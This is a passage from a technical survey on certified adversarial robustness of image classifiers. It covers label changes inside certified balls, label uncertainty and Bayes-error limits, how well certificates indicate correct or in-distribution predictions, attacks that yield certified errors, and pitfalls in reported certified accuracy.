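Tramèr and colleagues call the proof "mathematically correct". It establishes that the network outputs the original digit throughout the ball, and the network did so almost every time. The 12% figure follows from the 88% figure, because a network that always outputs the original digit disagrees with people exactly when they assign a different one.

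If the 87% certification rate also holds for the originals of the hand-edited images, then at least 75% of those originals (87 + 88 − 100) have a certificate that covers an image people read as another digit.

A simple classifier described by Jacobsen and colleagues shows how the true label can change within a certified ball. The classifier turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black, then passes the result to a network. If an image contains only pure black and pure white, changing each pixel by less than 0.5 doesn't affect what the network receives, so the classifier has a certificate for every ε below 0.5. But someone can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding a stroke of brightness 0.4 to the black background. People can see the stroke, but the classifier turns it black before the network receives the image, so the network still receives the original 1.

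At ε = 0.5, every image's ball contains the uniform grey image, so no classifier can have certificates for two images with different outputs.

Networks trained for robustness did worse on the altered images than an undefended network. On images altered at ε = 0.4 that people now labelled as a different digit, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. A network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 agreed 16% of the time, and a third, whose developers reported 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at ε = 0.4, agreed 8% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. The undefended network is no better overall, because ordinary attacks at these radii reduce its accuracy to zero.

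Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore changes this large and still do well on a test set because datasets contain features that predict the label and are *too* robust. The number of pixels brighter than one half should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive, and changes of 0.4 per pixel hardly affect it.

They also give a small mathematical model with two features. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign determines the true label. The second is +1 or −1, and in the cleaned-up dataset its sign matches the first's about 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature is about 99% accurate, even when each feature can be changed by up to 0.99. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5 can flip the true label. Test images cannot reveal this problem if the dataset never includes cases where the two features have opposite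 signs.

If the true label is the digit someone wrote, rather than the digit the image looks like, whether the network is correct can depend on how the image was produced. Suppose an attacker alters the scan of a 3 on a cheque so that it looks like a 5. If the network still classifies it as a 3, it is correct and has resisted the attack. But the certificate covers the image regardless of its history, and the same pixels could come from a badly lit scan of a real 5, which the network would also classify as a 3.

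### Distance and meaning

These results arise from a mismatch between the size of a change and its effect on what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple takes a change of ℓ2 size 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch looking the same. A classifier ought to respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any ℓ2 ball around the original photograph that contains one of the altered images also contains the other.

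Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) give a similar example for the ℓ∞ norm in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They alter a picture of a rose hip in four ways, each with a largest pixel change of 240 brightness levels out of 255. The picture still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change puts it in a different class. No ε handles all four correctly, because a ball large enough to contain them requires the wrong answer for the fourth picture, and a smaller ball leaves out the three harmless changes.

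Could a better distance solve this? Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to it than any image with a different label. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof has two short halves:

- Given an aligned distance, keep one example of each class. To classify a new image, find the closest example. It must have the right label, because the example of the correct class is closer than all the others. This classifier never errs.
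- Given a perfect classifier, define the distance between two images as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

Defining a small change so that it always preserves meaning is therefore the same problem as recognising things, and nobody can settle the definition before starting on recognition.

The lemma rules out only a distance that would guarantee a constant true label at every useful radius, though. Alignment must hold for all images at all distances, while a certificate requires only that one ball around one image stay inside one class. Even a crude norm can meet that requirement if the radius is small enough.

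Muthukumar and colleagues try to solve part of this problem with a measure based on the directions from an image towards training images of other classes. The measure rates a change as more threatening the further it goes in one of those directions. Noise and blur therefore score low, and a change towards another class scores high, even if both changes have the same norm. As expected from the lemma, the measure's information about meaning comes from labelled examples, so it can be wrong wherever those examples are a poor guide to the boundary between classes.

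### Smaller radii and other pictures

A change of 0.4 on MNIST amounts to 102 brightness levels, while certificates for colour photographs usually cover between 1 and 8. How much of the result still holds at these smaller radii?

Some evidence suggests that the true label can change within balls of intermediate radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Co and colleagues in which a pattern that changed pixel values by up to 16 levels made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. They also cite Sharif and colleagues, who reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures with changes of up to 25 levels.

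The best evidence at a commonly used radius comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 74% of test images under a standard set of attacks with a radius of 8 levels, a record at the time. They then showed people the altered images that had fooled the network. From the responses, they estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. For example, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse.

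The human study was small, and some of the images may have become unclear without clearly changing class. But the attacks were designed to find the network's mistakes, not changes in what people see, so they may have missed many images that would have misled people. If the estimate is right, then for one CIFAR-10 test image in ten, a certificate at 8 levels would guarantee that the network's answer is wrong, or at best doubtful, somewhere in the ball.

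Bartoldson and colleagues also collect earlier findings on the more detailed photographs in ImageNet. Small ℓ2 changes to these photographs can mislead people, especially if the attacker designs the changes against a robust network. Changes designed against ordinary networks misled only people who had to answer quickly.

Many certificates for photographs have a radius of 1 or 2 levels, which none of these results address. For randomized smoothing on ImageNet, the typical ℓ2 radius is also far below 19, and with the noise level used as an example earlier, it cannot exceed about 1.9. At such distances, a clear photograph of a goldfinch is very unlikely to have a neighbour that people would call something else.

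Yet label constancy cannot hold around every image, even within a radius of one brightness level. Any 8-bit image can be turned into any other in at most 255 steps, none of which changes any pixel by more than one level. If the first image shows a cat and the last shows a dog, people's answer must change from "cat" to something else at some step. The images just before and after that step differ by at most one level per pixel, so label constancy fails around both. This argument does not establish how often a camera produces such images.

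### The gap between classes

The main reply to this is that real images of different classes lie far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest image with a different label in four datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes).

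| Dataset | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Closest pair within the training set | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |

The distances between differently labelled images all exceed 2ε, so balls of the usual radius ε around these images never overlap. Yang and colleagues infer that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on all these images, and that robust networks lose accuracy because of how people train them.

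The measurement is good evidence for that purpose, but it does not establish that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. MNIST is a counterexample. At ε = 0.4, twice the radius is 0.8, less than the 0.812 between the closest test and training images of different digits, so every test image passes the separation test. Yet when one of the researchers who ran the digit experiment edited test images within 0.4, people saw a new digit 88% of the time.

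The reason is that the measurement covers only images in the dataset, and the boundary between two classes runs through the space between those images. Under the earlier rule, a two-pixel image counts as light only if its average brightness is above 0.85. Suppose the dataset has two images, (0.9, 0.9), which is light, and (0.1, 0.1), which is dark. They are 0.8 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. But the true label changes just 0.05 away from the light image. A classifier that answers "light" whenever the average is above 0.5 labels both images correctly and has a certificate of radius 0.3 at each. It also answers "light" at (0.7, 0.7), which is inside the ball around the light image but is dark under the rule.

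The distances between images of different classes give an upper limit on the radius within which the true label stays constant. If a cat image and a dog image are 0.212 apart, like the closest CIFAR-10 pair, the picture must stop being a cat somewhere on the straight line between them. If this happens in the first half, the label changes within 0.106 of the cat image. Otherwise the midpoint is still a cat, and it lies 0.106 from the dog image. At least one of the two images therefore has a label-constant ball of radius no greater than 0.106, or 27 brightness levels. The true radius may be much smaller, and experiments by Sharif's and Bartoldson's teams found changes in people's answers at 25 levels and at 8, respectively.

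Yang and colleagues note that their theorem covers every image the source could produce, but they measured only images that someone had collected. They expect close pairs from different classes to be too rare to appear in a test set. That is plausible for unaltered photographs, and it would mean that the true label rarely changes within the ball in ordinary use. It is less reassuring against an attacker, who can deliberately seek out or create rare images.

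Yang and colleagues removed a handful of exceptions, which they reasonably treat as noise. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled "1" in one place and "5" in the other, and Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated pictures that are each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. The distance between the two images in each pair is zero, so no radius is small enough to separate their labels.

### Images with more than one acceptable label

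When a ball crosses a boundary, a verifier can certify too much, but it can also report a violation that nobody should count as one. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a badly written 0 that also looks like a 6. The verifier α,β-CROWN finds a nearby image that the network labels "6" and reports it as a counterexample, although a person looking at that image would accept either answer.

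They checked the counterexamples for one small MNIST network and one small CIFAR-10 network by hand, at a radius of 0.03. For CIFAR-10, they judged the network's new label acceptable in 35 of 615 cases (5.7%), so those violations were not mistakes. For MNIST, they give a rate of 12.86%, but the counts they report come to 79 of 695, or 11.4%.

Hand-checking does not scale, so they also tried a panel of other networks in place of the expert, accepting any label that about 30% of the panel chose. With the panel, they found fewer of these cases, 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. They then changed the property to allow any label the panel accepts for the original image. This cut the share of unjustified violations on the MNIST network to 3.22%. Most failures of robustness were genuine, however, and the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307.

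Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, had already proposed a version that needs no panel. The system outputs a small set of labels, and the certificate guarantees that this set stays the same throughout the ball. Suppose a network gives "leopard" a score of 5.0, "jaguar" 4.8 and "bus" 1.0, and the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 0.5 within the radius. The lead of "leopard" over "jaguar" is only 0.2, too small to certify "leopard" alone, but both labels lead "bus" by at least 3.8, so the set {leopard, jaguar} gets a certificate.

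In one variant, the developers list in advance which labels may appear together, such as leopard and jaguar, or highway and pasture, which often share a satellite picture. Networks using these rules refused fewer images and had higher certified accuracy on datasets with many similar classes. However, the certificates guarantee less, and a person has to decide which confusions are harmless for a given use, since a rule that groups leopards with jaguars is fine for a photo album but useless for counting jaguars.

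### Uncertain labels and a ceiling on certified accuracy

Some images have no single true label to hold constant. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) measures this uncertainty with CIFAR-10H, in which many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's score is 1, minus the share of people who chose the recorded label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If the recorded label is "cat", and 70% of people say "cat" and 30% say "dog", the score is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. A score above 1 suggests that the recorded label is wrong, because more people chose another label. The best robust networks erred mostly on images with high scores, so Zhang and Evans suggest that systems abstain from classifying such images.

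Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, examine how such uncertainty affects certificates. In their setting, the true label is a fact about the world, but the image may not contain enough information to determine it. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable label. If a tenth of all images each have a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, and the labels of the rest are certain, the Bayes error is 4%.

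Uncertain labels reduce robustness more under the strictest definition. Zhang and Sun require a classifier to give one answer throughout the ball, and that answer must be right for every label an image in the ball might have. No classifier can do this where the label is uncertain, because any answer is sometimes wrong. In the example, the whole tenth of images with uncertain labels is therefore lost, not just 4%. Images with an uncertain neighbour in their ball are also lost.

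The limit remains even when each input has only one possible label. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the true label changes at 0.5, and ε is 0.05. The Bayes error is zero, but the ball around any input between 0.45 and 0.55 contains both labels, so no classifier can be both stable and correct throughout it. A classifier can therefore meet both conditions for at most 90% of inputs.

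Certified accuracy is usually counted by comparing every output in the ball with the label of the centre, so it misses errors at points whose true label differs from the centre's. A classifier that switches at 0.55 instead of 0.5 still scores 90%, but it is stable and right throughout the ball for only 85% of inputs. The difference comes from inputs between 0.45 and 0.5, which count towards the score even though their balls contain points the classifier gets wrong. When Zhang and Sun also checked the labels of neighbouring images, by sampling, the measured figure fell from 60.12% to 54.26% for one network on CIFAR-10, and from 73.78% to 41.66% for another on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

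For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, they calculate that certified accuracy, counted in the usual way, cannot exceed 67.49%. The best result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%, which would mean that little improvement was still possible. They answer the argument that real classes are well separated by pointing out that people disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images when several of them labelled each one. That is a fair point against treating labels as certain, although a single careless answer is presumably enough to make an image count as disputed.

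The theorem is sound, but the figure of 67.49% is doubtful. Computing it requires knowing how probable each image is in each class. Zhang and Sun estimated this by placing a smooth bump on each example, which is unreliable for images made of 3,072 numbers. Their ceiling is also meant to hold for all classifiers, certified or not, and it falls as the radius grows. Yet the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained still classified 74% of test images correctly under attack at 8/255, four times the radius used for the 67.49% figure. Attacks can miss counterexamples, but these attacks would have had to miss them on more than 6% of all test images for the ceiling to be correct even at 2/255. An error in the estimated probabilities is more likely.

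The limit is also weaker for less demanding guarantees. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that only have to keep their label on most of the ball. Uncertain labels still limit their accuracy, but only those within a much smaller distance of the image matter.

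## Is a certified prediction more likely to be correct?

A certificate is evidence that a label is correct, though not proof, if the classifier's correct predictions are certified at a higher rate than its incorrect ones. Anyone with labelled test images can check this by counting what share of each is certified.

In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) tested how often certified predictions were correct for German traffic signs. They trained four small ReLU networks, with 210 to 4,852 neurons, on the first ten classes of GTSRB, a standard collection of photographed signs. Their certifier, GPUPoly, propagates bounds without branching, so it is sound but incomplete. It checked whether each network's predicted class stays the same throughout an ℓ∞ ball around the image, which requires no true labels. The researchers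 then used the labels to separate correct certified predictions from incorrect ones, for 4,800 test images and 400 radii.

At radius zero every prediction trivially has a certificate. As the radius grows, right and wrong predictions both lose theirs, but the wrong ones lose them faster. One convolutional network, trained in the ordinary way, labelled 92.7% of the images correctly. At a radius of about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level, about 75% of all images were certified and correct and about 1% were certified and wrong. The other figures follow by subtraction:

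| Share of all images | Certificate | No certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 75% | 17.7% | 92.7% |
| Wrong label | 1% | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

Of the certified predictions, 98.7% (75 of every 76) are correct, compared with 92.7% of all predictions. The odds that a label is correct are about 13 to 1 overall and 75 to 1 for certified predictions. However, 24% of the images get no certificate, although the network labelled nearly three quarters of those correctly.

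The 98.7% depends heavily on the rough figure of 1% for the share of all images that were certified but misclassified. If that figure were really 1.5%, the result would be 98.0%, and if it were 0.5%, the result would be 99.3%. The gain was larger for the fully connected networks, which were right on about 85% of all images and about 96% of the certified ones (50% of all images were certified and correct, and 2% were certified and wrong). But almost half of their images had no certificate, a larger share than for the other networks.

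### Why errors tend to lose their certificates

A well-trained network's decision boundaries are close to the correct ones. Most of its errors therefore fall in the narrow strip between the two, near the network's own boundaries.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes from "dark" to "light" at 0.5, and the classifier switches at 0.55, so it is right on 95% of inputs. All its errors lie between 0.5 and 0.55, within 0.05 of the point where it switches. If we accept only answers with a certified radius above 0.05, we reject every error, but also the correct answers between 0.55 and 0.6.

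Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, found this pattern in real networks. They estimated each image's ℓ∞ distance to the nearest input with a different output by attacking the image with changes of various sizes. For one ordinary network, the median distance was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. These are upper estimates, not certificates. Both medians are less than a quarter of a brightness level, so at least half of the images this network classified correctly could not be certified at a radius of one full level.

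Adversarial training increased the median distance for correct predictions to 0.0033, but it also roughly tripled the median distance for incorrect ones, to 0.00049. Distance did not distinguish correct from incorrect predictions any better on this network after the training. A radius that excludes most of an ordinary network's errors may therefore include many of a robust network's errors.

The pattern does not hold when errors come from something other than a slightly misplaced boundary. Suppose that inputs above 0.9 in the one-dimensional example are really dark surfaces under a floodlight. The classifier calls them all "light", and they lie further from its boundary than any other input it calls "light". Its accuracy is now 85% over all inputs. Accepting only answers with a radius of at least 0.05 raises accuracy among accepted answers to 89%, but requiring 0.3 lowers it to 75%, because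 the extra answers the stricter rule rejects are all correct and it still accepts every floodlit surface.

Franco and colleagues found that this evidence weakened when they altered the traffic signs. They measured it by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 50% means that the radius carries no information about whether a prediction is right. For the ordinary convolutional network, the AUC was 85.7% on unaltered signs, 79.7% on blurred ones and 69.0% on signs rotated by up to 30 degrees. The network made the most mistakes when the researchers rescaled the signs by random factors between 0.1 and 1, which lowered accuracy to 38.6% and the AUC to 50.9%.

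### Larger networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the traffic-sign study on large networks, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports figures that allow the same calculation for randomized smoothing on ImageNet. It covers a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer preceded by a denoiser, both with σ = 0.5. The table gives the share of test images that are certified, the share that are both certified and labeled correctly, and the share of certified images that are labeled correctly.

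| ℓ2 radius | ResNet-50: certified | Certified and right | Right, if certified | Transformer: certified | Certified and right | Right, if certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 76.2% | 91.8% | 59.4% | 64.7% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 82.6% | 79.0% | 55.2% | 69.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 87.1% | 68.4% | 51.6% | 75.4% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 48.2% | 80.6% |

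Predictions with a larger certified radius are again more likely to be correct, but certified errors are far more common than on the traffic signs. At radius 0.25, about 17% of the ResNet's certified predictions and about 30% of the transformer's are wrong. The transformer certifies 14 percentage points more images than the ResNet at that radius, but correct predictions account for fewer than 2 of those points. The transformer was given five times as many noisy copies of each image, which makes certificates slightly easier to get but cannot explain why the extra ones are mostly wrong.

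For smoothing, the correlation arises because the certified radius depends only on σ and the lower bound on p_A. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.25 means that at least 69% of noisy copies get the top label, and a radius of 0.75 means at least 93%. Each row of the table therefore corresponds to a minimum level of agreement among the noisy copies. The certificate provides no evidence that the label is correct beyond this agreement.

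Radii are an even poorer guide when we compare different classifiers. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that a classifier that always gives the same label can exceed any average certified radius, if it takes enough noisy samples. Wrong answers count as zero in this average, so with ten equally common labels, the classifier's average is a tenth of the largest possible radius. That largest radius grows without limit, though very slowly, with the number of samples.

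### Far from the training data

In the floodlight example, the errors had large radii because they were far from the boundary. A theorem by Franco and colleagues shows that every ReLU network behaves similarly at sufficiently extreme inputs. It builds on a result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018).

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function plus a constant. Suppose that no region gives two labels identical weights. Then for almost every non-zero input x there is a factor α > 0 and a label k such that

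f_k(z) − f_t(z) > 0 for every other label t and every z in the ball around αx,

provided the ball lies inside one region. Here f_k is the score for label k, so the inequality says that the network outputs k throughout the ball.

The proof follows a straight line from zero through x and beyond. There are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one and never leaves it. From then on, the top label's lead over any other at αx is α times a fixed positive number, plus a constant. Moving within a ball of fixed radius can reduce this lead by at most a fixed amount. When α is large enough, the lead exceeds that amount, so the ball gets a certificate.

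The two-pixel linear classifier has only one region, so it shows the effect directly. Its score at α · (0.9, 0.9) is 6.3α − 5, and dividing by 7 gives the ℓ∞ radius:

- at (0.9, 0.9), the radius is 0.19;
- at (9, 9), it is 8.3;
- at (90, 90), it is 89.

Pixel values of 9 and 90 do not exist, however, because image values lie between 0 and 1. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the extreme inputs in the theorem unlikely in practice. They also note that whether the whole ball fits inside one region depends on the kind of certificate. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes the same reservation about the result of Hein's team, since confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded. Hein and his co-authors treat images separately, with a training method that lowers confidence away from the data. The theorem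 therefore does not establish how a traffic-sign network would respond to a photograph of a frog, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Pictures that belong to no class

Franco and colleagues gave their networks out-of-distribution inputs, which are pictures of a kind absent from the training and test data. A network trained on traffic signs has no right answer for a picture of a frog, so any certified prediction it makes for one is wrong. The researchers compared the certified radius with scores already used to detect such pictures. One is softmax confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its top label. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those of the training images.

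In the table, the AUC is the chance that a score ranks a familiar image above a foreign one. All the networks are convolutional.

| Familiar images and training method | Foreign images | Certified radius | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, training with random noise | Japanese characters | 90.2 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| MNIST digits, ordinary training | Latin letters | 81.9 | 79.3 | 91.4 |
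| MNIST digits, ordinary training | Clothing | 78.3 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Traffic signs, adversarial training | House numbers | 70.3 | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Traffic signs, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 73.8 |
| Traffic signs, training with foreign images | CIFAR-10 | 18.9 | 97.9 | 97.8 |

On MNIST, the radius did comparatively well. For the network trained with noise, it separated digits from Japanese characters better than the four other scores tested. For the ordinary network, it beat softmax confidence on Latin letters, but not the Mahalanobis distance. Results on the colour images were worse, and with adversarial training the radius separated signs from CIFAR-10 pictures only slightly better than guessing.

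In the last row, the certified radius did worse than guessing. This network was also trained on unrelated ImageNet pictures, a method called outlier exposure that teaches a network to be unsure about foreign images. Its softmax confidence distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from traffic signs almost perfectly, but a traffic sign had a larger certified radius than a CIFAR-10 picture only 19% of the time. At a radius small enough to certify 95% of the signs, 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures also got certificates.

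Franco and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure makes the scores change more slowly around foreign images. This would explain why the two measures disagree, since the radius depends on the top label's lead divided by how fast that lead can shrink. A network can therefore have very low confidence in its label for an image and still be very stable around that image. For example, a lead of 0.1 that shrinks by at most 0.1 per unit of distance gives a radius of 1, while a lead of 5 that shrinks by up to 20 per unit gives a radius of only 0.25.

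The paper presents this row as confirmation of its theorem, but the theorem concerns inputs outside the range of possible images and does not predict this result. The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem against using certificates to detect foreign images, even though the networks are small and GPUPoly processed only 1,000 images from each test set.

### Errors that an attacker chooses

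So far nobody has tried to make the certificates misleading. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, work out what happens when someone does. Their classifier withholds its answer if the input is within a distance γ of its boundary. They give each image a signed margin, which is its distance to the boundary if the label is right and minus that distance if it is wrong. Let F(m) be the share of images whose signed margin is below m. They prove two things:

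- The share of unaltered images with a wrong or withheld answer is F(γ).
- The share of images for which an attacker with budget ε can get a wrong answer accepted is at most F(ε − γ).

With no attacker, ε is zero and F(−γ) is the share of certified errors. For the traffic-sign network at γ = 0.003, that was about 1%. If an attacker can change each pixel value by 0.003, the bound becomes F(0), the network's ordinary error rate of 7.3%. The extra errors come from images that were already misclassified but lay close to the boundary. The attacker can push them further into the wrong region, where they get a certificate. The 98.7% figure therefore holds only for unaltered images.

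If ε is larger than γ, the attacker can also create new certified errors, as in the earlier two-pixel example. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this by searching for changes that produced both a wrong label and a large certified radius. The changes were large in ℓ2 size but smooth, like faint shading, so people hardly notice them. In one ImageNet example, the original photograph had a radius of 0.13 and the altered, mislabelled one had a radius of 0.24.

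With smoothing at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the altered images had a mean radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. Anyone who took a larger radius as a sign of a correct label would have trusted the wrong labels more. Ghiasi and colleagues say that their altered images generally had larger mean radii than natural ones, but their ImageNet results support this only at the lowest noise level, where the means were 0.31 and 0.30. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the mean was 0.38 for altered images and 0.61 for natural ones. To save computing time, Ghiasi and colleagues had tried only ten of the possible wrong labels on ImageNet.

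They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to certify with interval bounds. For nine small networks at a radius of 8 brightness levels, about 33% of the altered images got a wrong label with a valid certificate, while only about 28% of natural images got a correct label with one.

### Grounds for withholding an answer

When an image gets no certificate, the system can abstain or, as Mangal and colleagues suggest, flag it for a person. Withholding answers that are likely to be wrong is called selective prediction, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as a way for a system to defer to an expert, a stronger model or further data. For this purpose, the certificate has to be compared with signals that take less computation, above all softmax confidence.

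Franco and colleagues did not test whether withholding the 24% of traffic signs with the lowest confidence would have removed as many errors. Yan and Weng compared their estimated distances with softmax confidence, on networks they had trained to keep errors close to the boundary. Distance was better at separating right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 95.9% against 93.7% for confidence, but worse on ImageNet, with 84.7% against 86.8%. To catch 95% of the errors on ImageNet, a system would also have to reject 53% of the right answers if it used distance, and 47% if it used confidence.

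They also found that an accurate estimate of the distance mattered little for spotting errors. Their fastest estimation method processed 825 images per second, almost as many as softmax confidence alone, while GPUPoly needed about 20 minutes per radius for 1,000 images on Franco's largest network. A proof is therefore hard to justify if the only aim is to find ordinary mistakes. It is worth the computing time when someone may be making small changes to the images, since neither confidence nor an estimated distance guarantees that the classification will stay the same under those changes.

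A refusal can also result from too little sampling rather than from a difficult image. Cohen and colleagues report that their smoothed ImageNet classifier withheld its answer on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each and on 4% when it used 10,000, with the same network and images. With 100 copies it was right on 65% of all images, so about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

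Confidence scores can come with a guarantee about correctness, which robustness certificates do not provide. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses labelled images to set thresholds on confidence scores and feature distance so that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted CIFAR-10 images stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, the observed error rate was about 2%. The guarantee applies to the average over many images, not to any single image, and holds only for unaltered images from the same source as the labelled ones.

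The signals detect different failures, so a system may need several of them. Franco and colleagues recommend adding a detector for foreign images to the certificate check, but leave testing the combination to future work. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a classifier that learns when to abstain. It usually abstained on pure noise, which a rule based only on distance to the decision boundary might accept.

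Instead of withholding a prediction when the smoothed classifier is unsure, a system can also send the image to a more accurate network that has no certificates, as Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) do in *Robust and Accurate*. On ImageNet, the combined system was right on 80.0% of unaltered images, compared with 57.2% for the smoothed classifier alone. However, its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, meaning the share of images it classified correctly with a certificate at that radius, fell from 42.2% to 28.2%.

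## What do certificates on test images say about new images?

Researchers usually report the robustness of a classifier as its certified accuracy at a stated radius. For n test images x₁, …, xₙ with recorded labels y₁, …, yₙ,

certified accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images xᵢ with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and a certificate of radius ε).

At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy, and its value never rises as ε grows. Brau and colleagues point out that this value is a lower bound on the share of test images that are both correctly classified and locally robust, since a certifier may fail to prove that a robust image is robust.

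For ℓ2 balls, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest figures from Lipschitz margins. Its networks have up to two billion weights and are built from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input. For ℓ∞ balls, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains a small ReLU network using interval bounds and the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher network, then checks it with α,β-CROWN. At the larger ℓ∞ radius, an older design called SortNet still does better.

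| Test images | Norm and radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 41.2% | 57.0% |
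| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | LipNeXt, trained for this radius | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt depend on extra training images made by an image generator. Without them, a smaller version reached 73.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 85.0% accuracy on unaltered images. The largest dataset Melis and colleagues used was TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where certified accuracy was 28.2% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

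All the certificates in the table are deterministic. Randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic certificates, does much better on ImageNet. Horváth and colleagues report 42.2% for their smoothed classifier at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, nearly twice the LipNeXt figure.

Certified accuracy does not determine how often a certified answer is right. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet and misclassifies 43.0% of the images, but these figures don't determine how many of the errors are certified. The share of certified answers that are correct could be anywhere from 49% (41.2 of every 84.2), if all the errors are certified, to 100%, if none are. For CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the same calculation gives a range from 92% to 100%. Researchers could remove this uncertainty by also reporting how many errors are certified, which takes no extra computation.

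### The recorded labels

The certifier checks only one of the two conditions an image must meet to count toward certified accuracy. Checking the other, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, means comparing the output with the label someone recorded for the image, so any error in the labels carries over into the certified accuracy.

If a share η of the recorded labels is wrong, correcting them can change the published figure by at most η in either direction. Where a label is wrong, a network loses credit for a correct answer, or gains credit for a certified error if it has learned the annotator's mistake. On the SVHN picture that appears under both "1" and "5", a classifier that answers either digit gets credit for exactly one of the two copies.

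With η at 1%, LipNeXt's 81.7% could be off by up to one percentage point in either direction, which matters little for a rough idea of its quality. Label errors matter more when comparing methods with similar scores. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues lead the next-best method by 0.48 percentage points, and wrong labels on half a percent of the images could account for the whole lead. Label errors also matter when error rates are very low. Rechecking every image on which the network and the label disagree would still miss the images on which both are wrong in the same way, and these count as successes.

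### A lower bound on accuracy under attack

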